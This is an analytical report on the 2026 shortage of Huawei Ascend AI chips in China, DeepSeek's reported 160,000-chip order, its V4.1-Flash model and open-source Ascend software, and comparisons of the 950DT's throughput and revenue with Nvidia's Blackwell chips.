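### Signs of shortage from June to November

At the end of June, Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, said in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) that demand for AI chips in China still exceeded supply. By late August, Huawei's older chip, the 910C, had sold out, and Chinese chips could not fully replace Nvidia's H200, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026). Huawei could not easily make more 910Cs because their supply depended on a shrinking stock of foreign memory.

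Nvidia had by then sold some H200s to Chinese customers, but not enough to close the gap. Huxiu cites Nvidia's report for the quarter to 26 July, which puts these sales at less than 1% of the company's $89 billion data centre revenue. At the price Chinese buyers had agreed to earlier in the year, about $27,000 each, that comes to fewer than 33,000 chips, out of the up to 750,000 that the US government had cleared.

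Prices then rose. On 10 September, Reuters reported that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). The Straits Times put the increase at 60%. Huxiu writes that the price of the 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000. Reuters' sources blamed the cost of HBM, so the increases are evidence of scarce parts as well as strong demand, and may not have raised Huawei's profits.

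At the new price of $37,255, the 950DT offers only about half as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300 at $40,000. Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000, at which the two chips would have been equal on that measure. Chinese companies were willing to consider the higher price because they could not freely buy the B300.

Huawei publicly acknowledged the shortage at its annual conference on 17 September. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, called this "a candid admission that supply cannot keep up". *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (Компьютерное Обозрение, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that Huawei was limiting foreign deliveries because it could not fully meet demand in China. *Lufta e çipave IA/ Huawei kufizon shitjet jashtë Kinës, kërkesa tejkalon prodhimin* (Shqipmedia, 2026) quotes Huawei as saying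 that it lacked the capacity to meet even domestic demand. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, concluded that AMD and Nvidia no longer had to worry.

That weakens one of Jensen Huang's warnings from the spring, that models tuned for Huawei would lead customers in other countries to buy Chinese chips. Huawei has few chips to sell them, at least for now. Xu later repeated that Ascend was far from meeting Chinese demand, and urged suppliers to work "a bit faster" and "produce a bit more".

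Huawei's statements are consistent with the price increases, the late 950DT and outside estimates of memory supply, though a seller has some reason to advertise strong demand. The statements do not show how large the unmet demand is, because customers may order more than they need when they expect to receive only part of their order.

At the conference, Huawei also announced earlier dates for its next chips. According to AsiaOne, the 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, while the previous roadmap had the 960 due at the end of 2027. The new designs may not ease the shortage, because Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 on the same process as the 950. If Huawei gets the extra speed by using more silicon in each chip, it will get fewer chips from each wafer.

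The shortage is visible in the size of China's data centres. In November, Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less work for the same energy. The estimate compares only two sites, so the overall gap between China and the United States could be smaller or larger.

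### Demand for other Chinese chipmakers

Customers who cannot get Ascend chips can run V4 on several other Chinese chips. Switching takes engineering time, but a cloud company loses business while it waits for Huawei. Beijing's guidance also favours Chinese chips in general, so a buyer can follow it without choosing Huawei.

The clearest example is Iluvatar CoreX, a small chipmaker in Shanghai. According to Huxiu, Reuters reported in September that Iluvatar's shipments to ByteDance had doubled in 2026 to 100,000 chips, and that Iluvatar had given ByteDance some chips it had meant to use itself. Neither company commented. Cambricon, a much better-known chipmaker, shipped only about 116,000 cards to all its customers in 2025.

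Bernstein's forecasts also imply a shift to smaller suppliers. Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40% of China's AI chip market in 2025, which left about 20% for everyone else. For 2026 it predicted about 8% for Nvidia and 50% for Huawei, ABC News reports. That would leave about 42% for other suppliers, a gain of about 22 percentage points, compared with about 10 for Huawei.

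But these companies face some of the same shortages. Cambricon raised the indicated price of its next chip, tentatively called the 690, by 20% to 30% in two months, and MetaX and Iluvatar raised their prices by similar amounts. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are also competing with Huawei for CXMT's memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of that memory will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028. Until CXMT makes much more HBM, a rival that gets more of it can take orders Huawei cannot fill, but this will leave Huawei with less for its own 950DT.

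## DeepSeek becomes Huawei's customer and software partner, September to December 2026

In early September 2026, while Huawei was raising prices for scarce chips, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek wanted to buy a large number of them. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre it was building in Inner Mongolia. It wanted them for inference and had no plan at the time to train models on them.

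The site is at Ulanqab and would have roughly one gigawatt of capacity, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. It could begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan, and Bloomberg's sources were anonymous.

According to 电脑商情在线's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026), Huawei might need more than a year to deliver all the chips, and they would provide only part of the site's computing capacity. The site's power supply is consistent with the chips providing only part of the capacity, because one gigawatt divided among 160,000 chips is 6.25 kilowatts each, several times what an AI chip needs even with its share of the servers and cooling. The two companies would also jointly design the site's supernodes to process long texts faster and more cheaply.

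AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026), an AI-drafted summary of a Taiwanese news report, values the order at $2.56 billion, or $16,000 per chip. It doesn't explain where this price comes from. A few days later, Huawei was quoting more than $37,000 per card, which would put the order at about $6 billion. DeepSeek may have negotiated a discount, or the lower estimate may be out of date.

The order is large for Huawei, which Epoch AI expected to make about 320,000 950DTs in all of 2026, twice what DeepSeek wanted. A purchase of this size would be better evidence of DeepSeek's confidence in Ascend than its statements in April. But DeepSeek could not legally buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the order doesn't show which chips it would have preferred.

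### V4.1-Flash

In September DeepSeek also released V4.1-Flash, the successor to V4-Flash. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, says input had become a growing share of the model's work because of agents. An agent may read tens of thousands of tokens of code and tool output before it writes a few hundred. DeepSeek therefore tried to reduce the computation needed to process input and to shrink the KV cache further.

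| | V4-Flash | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 284 billion | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in a separate memory module |
| Active for each token of the prompt | 13 billion | 8 billion |
| Active for each token of the answer | 13 billion | 16 billion |
| Cache in the chip's memory, per token | about 3,600 bytes | 890 bytes |
| Tokens in pre-training | 32 trillion | 45 trillion |
| Input | text | text and images |

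In most models, every prompt token has to pass through every layer because each layer makes its own cache entries. In V4.1-Flash, the lower 20 of the 40 layers process the whole prompt, and the model then calculates the upper 20 layers' cache entries directly from the output of layer 20. Most prompt tokens can therefore skip most of the work in the upper layers, which nearly halves the arithmetic in prefill.

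V4.1-Flash saves cache memory by sharing entries between layers. Some layers compute their own merged entries and select which to read, as in V4's Compressed Sparse Attention. Others reuse an earlier layer's entries but make their own selection, and the rest reuse both the entries and the selection. DeepSeek also stores the main entries as four-bit numbers. The cache for a million tokens takes up 0.89 GB, compared with about 5 GB in V4-Pro.

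The model also saves about an eighth as much cache on disk between requests as V4-Flash, because it no longer stores the unmerged entries for its sliding window. It rebuilds them approximately by reprocessing a single window of tokens, where V4 needed one for every layer. DeepSeek found that the approximation made almost no difference to quality.

DeepSeek used some of the memory it saved for a bigger model. If V4.1-Flash stores its weights at about half a byte each, they take up roughly 134 GB more than V4-Flash's, not counting the separate memory module. The smaller cache saves that much memory when about 50 conversations of a million tokens each are added together.

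The model also uses speculative decoding, in which a small extra module drafts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. Decode spends much of its time reading weights from memory, so checking several tokens at once takes little longer than generating one. This is especially useful on chips with slow memory.

### The Ascend programming tools of 30 September

On 30 September DeepSeek said it had worked with Huawei on programming tools for Ascend chips, and it published the code for six tools. Huawei had "provided full support", according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026), and the two companies had also developed a supernode solution for 128 Ascend 950 chips.

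| Tool | What it does on Ascend chips |
|---|---|
| TileLang | Turns code written in a general chip-programming language into instructions for Ascend |
| DeepGEMM | Multiplies matrices |
| FlashMLA | Calculates attention over the selected cache entries |
| DeepEP | Moves data between chips that hold different experts |
| TileKernels | Provides kernels for other operations |
| DeepSelect | Picks items from a list, for example the experts for a token |

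According to *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* (赵, 2026), DeepSeek had already published counterparts for Nvidia chips, so a developer who knows those should find the Ascend versions familiar. DeepSeek said an independent Chinese software ecosystem first needed a universal programming language that was easy to use and could still get full performance from the hardware. It recommended TileLang, which it called simpler than CUDA.

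DeepSeek improved two of the tools in late November. 赵 reports that FlashMLA then used 98.5% of the chip's arithmetic capacity in prefill and 86.1% in decode, while DeepEP reached 90% to 95% of the maximum link speed across 8 to 32 chips. The FlashMLA percentages are consistent with its published speeds of 425 trillion operations per second in prefill and 372 trillion in decode, since both imply a peak of about 432 trillion. FlashMLA is so close to that peak in prefill that better code probably can't make this part of prefill much faster on the same chip.

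### SemiAnalysis's tests of the 950PR

On 21 October Shan and Patel of SemiAnalysis published measurements of a 950PR. The chip they tested had 28 cores for multiplying matrices and drew 203 watts while idle.

One test measured how long the chip waits for data. It ran a program in which each number gives the location of the next, so the chip can't fetch anything in advance. Each read took about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 copies of the program running, 182 with 56 copies, and 391 with 64. The jump between 56 and 64 copies suggests that the chip has 56 working cores for simpler operations and that the last eight copies had to wait for a free core.

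Shan and Patel also compared delays from different cores and worked out which ones sit on the same die. In each unit, one matrix core works with two of the simpler cores. Programmers can use this information to keep data close to the cores that need it, but the delays don't measure how fast the chip runs a language model.

Shan and Patel described the partnership as a trade in which "each supplies exactly what the other lacks". Huawei has chips and basic software, but even with its own Pangu models, it has no leading AI laboratory to prove what the chips can do. DeepSeek has the models and the engineers but can't buy enough computing power. The two analysts expected DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

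The description fits the September order and the software releases. But Huawei could not yet supply as many chips as DeepSeek wanted, so the forecast depends on Huawei's production as well as the quality of the software.

### DeepInfer

On 20 October DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the program that runs its large-scale model services. It works on Nvidia and Ascend chips, spreads a model across many of them and supports speculative decoding, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). A companion tool, deepseek-recipe, prepares requests and processes answers the same way DeepSeek's own service does.

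The September tools speed up individual operations. DeepInfer combines them into a working service, groups requests for processing and places their caches. On 1 December DeepSeek added the production code it used on Ascend. One addition prepares the next batch while the chips are still processing the current one. The licence lets other companies use and change the code.

The public release supports only V4.1-Flash, though DeepSeek plans to add later models. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, describes the release as providing "offline inference", which means processing prepared batches of requests. A cloud company may still have to build the part that receives live traffic.

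Several Chinese chipmakers supported V4 from the start, but DeepInfer supports only two chip families, Huawei's Ascend 950 and Nvidia's Blackwell. This gives Huawei an advantage over its domestic rivals, at least until they adapt the code to their own chips.

### Joint chip design and the plan for V5

Hess (2026) reports in *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia* that DeepSeek was also trying to influence the design of Huawei's future AI chips and was working with the company more closely than customers normally do. It is not known which chips these were or what changes DeepSeek wanted. Huawei had scheduled its next chip, the 960DT, for early 2027. That was probably too soon for major changes, so any large effect is more likely in a later generation.

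DeepSeek has advised a chipmaker before, according to Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI. He said on a podcast that Jensen Huang once visited DeepSeek to consult its engineers, who suggested design changes to relieve a data-transfer bottleneck in Nvidia's chips. 凤凰网, which relays the story, dates the visit to around the release of V3 in late 2024.

In early November, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) reported that DeepSeek planned to use Ascend 950 chips as the main training hardware for its next model. A month later, 赵 wrote that several sources expected DeepSeek to train a new model on the next generation of Ascend, which would be the 960. Either plan would go beyond the one reported in September, which was to use DeepSeek's 160,000 chips only for inference. DeepSeek may have changed its mind, or it may plan to train V5 on chips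 other than those 160,000.

By Cunningham's estimates, 160,000 of the 950DTs could do V4-Pro's pre-training in just over six days. V5 may well require much more computation, but even ten times as much would take about two months, so raw speed should not be the main obstacle. Keeping so many chips working together without failures is harder, and DeepSeek did not manage it with R2 on the older Ascend chips in 2025.

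The software released so far solves only part of that problem. Training, like inference, multiplies matrices and moves data between experts, so DeepGEMM and DeepEP may help. But DeepInfer only runs finished models, and the slowest calculation in the Shenzhen trial was the backward pass of attention, which inference does not use. Huawei said in September that it expected customers to use its AI systems widely for training in 2027.

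If DeepSeek publishes V5's weights, outsiders may be able to check part of the claim. They could use the method that traced V4 to Blackwell chips to test whether V5's weights started on Nvidia hardware.

### The live service figures of 1 December

With the Ascend code, DeepSeek published data from its own service running V4.1-Flash on 950DT chips. TechNode describes the data as a two-hour snapshot.

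| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Average input | 98,440 tokens |
| Share of input already in the cache | 97.2% |
| Time to the first token, median | 277 milliseconds |
| Time to the first token, 90th percentile | 459 milliseconds |
| Output speed for each stream | 137.9 tokens per second |
| Calculated revenue per card | 117.9 yuan per hour |

Half of the requests started to produce an answer within 277 milliseconds. That is less remarkable than it sounds for an input as long as a novel, because 97.2% of the input was in the cache and the chip had to read only about 2,750 new tokens in an average request.

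A card can process about 26,000 new tokens per second, according to *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通* (大G看科技, 2026). At that rate, 2,750 tokens take about 0.1 seconds and all 98,440 would take 3.8 seconds. The short wait therefore depends on how well DeepSeek reuses its cache as well as on the chip's speed. A user who uploads a long new document would wait longer.

The cached share is realistic for agents, but it would be much lower for a company whose users mostly ask unrelated questions about new documents.

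The output speed depends less on how much of the input is new. At about 138 tokens per second, the model generates text much faster than a person can read, which is useful for agents that produce long reasoning or code. The small cache helps output speed. At 890 bytes per token, an average conversation takes up about 88 MB, so 64 conversations need less than 6 GB of a card's memory.

The revenue is an estimate, not money that DeepSeek received. 财新网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码 每卡每小时收入118元* (2026) notes that DeepSeek calculated it from its off-peak API prices and assumed that the cards were working at 80% of capacity. DeepSeek charges more at busy times, so 大G看科技 considers the figure conservative.

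At off-peak prices, a million input tokens cost 0.02 yuan if they are in the cache and 1 yuan if they are new. 大G看科技 concludes that new input, 2.8% of all input, brings in 59% of the revenue and cached input the other 41%. These can only be shares of input revenue, because they add up to 100% without the output tokens, for which DeepSeek also charges.

### The comparison with Blackwell

DeepSeek compared the 117.9 yuan with 318.1 yuan for a rival's card, which it did not name. 赵 thinks the card is probably Nvidia's B200 or GB200, because DeepInfer's hardware requirements name Blackwell, the design both use. If so, a 950DT earns 37% as much as a Blackwell chip. 凤凰网 says the rival's figure came from public benchmark data, so DeepSeek may have compared a live service on Ascend with a test on Nvidia.

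钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* compares the two chips in more detail, using approximate values read off charts in DeepSeek's code repository. The charts compare the chips under the same conditions, with inputs of about 130,000 tokens.

| Users per chip | 950DT, output tokens per second | B200, output tokens per second | 950DT as share of B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 84% |
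| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

With eight users, Huawei's 950DT and Nvidia's B200 are almost equally fast, probably because both spend much of their time on fixed delays such as starting kernels and waiting for other chips. Nvidia's advantage grows as more users share a chip. At 256 users, the 950DT generates 36% as many tokens as the B200. Memory bandwidth alone can't explain that gap, because the 950DT is rated at half the B200's bandwidth. By 钛媒体's figures, its eight-bit arithmetic speed is 18% of the B200's.

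钛媒体 infers from the live speed of 138 tokens per second that DeepSeek runs about 64 users per card, and takes 47% as the realistic comparison. This is too favourable to Huawei, because with 64 users the B200 gives each user about 280 tokens per second, twice as many. A company that only needs 138 could put more users on the B200. Interpolation in the table suggests that at that speed the B200 could serve about 185 users and generate 25,500 tokens per second, while the 950DT could serve about 59 and generate 8,200, about a third as many.

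In prefill, the 950DT processed 29,900 to 31,900 tokens per second and the B200 processed 79,500 to 87,500, so the 950DT ran at about 37% of the B200's speed at every batch size. This is twice what their arithmetic speeds would suggest, which means the B200 used a smaller fraction of its capacity than the 950DT did, so better software may speed up the B200 more.

The estimates for prefill, decode and revenue are all close to a third, so DeepSeek's figure is plausible. But they all come from DeepSeek, which has an interest in showing that its new supplier's chips work well. Outsiders with both chips can repeat the comparison using the published code.

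### How long a card takes to earn back its price

At the $16,000 per chip implied by the order estimate, and at 7 yuan to the dollar, a 950DT would earn its own price in

16,000 × 7 / 117.9 ≈ 950 hours

or about 40 days. The result depends heavily on the price.

| Price of a 950DT | In yuan | Hours to earn it back | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for DeepSeek's order, $16,000 | 112,000 | 950 | 40 |
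| Epoch AI's assumption, $20,000 | 140,000 | 1,190 | 49 |
| Huawei's quote in September, about $37,000 | 250,000 | 2,120 | 88 |

This is revenue and not profit. The calculation leaves out:

- the servers around the chips, including ordinary processors, memory and disks for the saved caches
- the network that links the chips, and the building
- electricity and cooling
- staff, and the cost of developing the model
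- hours when the cards have less work than in the sample, or none
- requests that bring in no money, such as those from DeepSeek's free chatbot

Electricity is probably one of the smaller costs. If a card and its share of the other equipment drew two kilowatts, the power would cost 1 yuan an hour at 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour.

Idle time could matter much more. 钛媒体 puts DeepSeek's traffic at 155 trillion tokens a day. With 97.2% of input in the cache, DeepSeek earns an average of about 0.047 yuan per million input tokens. If all revenue came from input, a card earning 117.9 yuan an hour would process about 60 billion tokens a day, and some 2,600 cards could handle all of DeepSeek's traffic. Even if output brought in three quarters of the revenue, about 10,400 cards would be enough.

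DeepSeek also runs larger models, which need more chips for the same number of tokens, and it needs spare capacity for busy hours. But 160,000 cards could serve far more V4.1-Flash traffic than DeepSeek had in December, so multiplying 117.9 yuan by the whole order would greatly overstate its likely income unless usage grew many times over. The new site is due to open in late 2027 at the earliest, so DeepSeek may be planning for such growth, for larger models or for training.

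The 950DT's value relative to Nvidia's chips also depends on its price. According to 大G看科技, a card that earns 37% as much as a rival is worth buying only if its total cost is less than 37% of the rival's. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, at $40,000, which makes the limit about $14,800. A 950DT at $16,000 would be slightly above that. At Huawei's September quote, it would be poor value for a buyer who could choose freely, but Chinese companies couldn't.

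### What the December figures add to the evidence from April

In April the South China Morning Post reported that Huawei said its supernodes were "fully adapted" to V4, but there were no public figures on how fast they ran it. The December data show that a major AI company now serves paying customers on Ascend at a speed they are likely to accept, and roughly how many chips it needs to do so.

The good results in December do not show that V4 ran equally well on the hardware available at its release, because they come from a different model on a different chip. V4.1-Flash came out five months after V4 and uses a much smaller cache. The 950DT reads its memory two and a half times as fast as the 950PR, the chip that companies were ordering in the spring.

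DeepSeek also published no live figures for V4-Pro, the model whose capacity was scarcest in April. The December figures don't cover how often the chips fail, how much energy they use per token, or what share of DeepSeek's traffic runs on Ascend. A two-hour sample is too short to measure reliability. DeepSeek said only that the Ascend system was carrying large-scale user traffic.

DeepInfer's support for Blackwell is weak evidence that DeepSeek was still using Blackwell chips to run some of its own services. DeepSeek describes DeepInfer as the software behind those services, but the software is also for outside developers, many of whom have Blackwell chips.

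The published code may matter more to other Chinese companies than DeepSeek's own results. Liu Dingding, a technology analyst, told Chu that small and medium-sized teams no longer had to start their low-level optimisation from scratch. AI Proem had predicted this kind of benefit in the spring.

### Share prices, budgets and chip policy

Investors reacted to the release the next day, 2 December, when shares in several Chinese companies linked to Huawei's AI business rose by the maximum the stock exchange allows in one day. Shares in one of them, Creative Information, rose 20% within two minutes of the market opening, according to 赵.

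DeepSeek's announcement can't explain the whole rally. Chu reports that two of the companies, Changshan Beiming and Talkweb, had reached the daily limit for the fifth trading day in a row, so their rise began before the announcement. Huawei is not listed, so these are its partners' shares, and their prices are at best an indirect measure of demand for Huawei's chips.

The best guide to company budgets in 2027 is still Bloomberg Intelligence's July survey, in which executives expected to spend 46% of their accelerator budgets on Chinese products over the following 12 months. The survey came before DeepInfer and before Huawei's price increases in September. Higher prices could raise the Chinese share of spending even if companies received no more chips. DeepSeek's order is likely to add to spending in 2027, because Huawei would probably need most of the year to fill it.

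Other Chinese chipmakers were preparing new products. Biren told Chu that its next chip, the BR20X, matched Nvidia's H200 and that leading customers were testing it. If those tests confirm Biren's claim, companies that can't get enough 950DTs will have another option. The Chinese company SenseTime said more than ten domestic chipmakers supported its latest model on release day.

In the autumn, the US government tried to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad. 大G看科技 wrote in early December that even rented computing power had recently been cut off. Companies that relied on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres now had a stronger reason to order from Huawei, whatever they thought of its hardware.

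Jensen Huang, who had recently returned as Nvidia's chief executive after a short absence, spent about 12 hours in closed hearings before US lawmakers on 1 December, the day DeepSeek published its Ascend code. He said Nvidia complied with all export control laws. Liu told Chu that Nvidia now had to ease its sales restrictions on China or lower its prices. Washington and Beijing impose those restrictions, so Nvidia cannot lift them.
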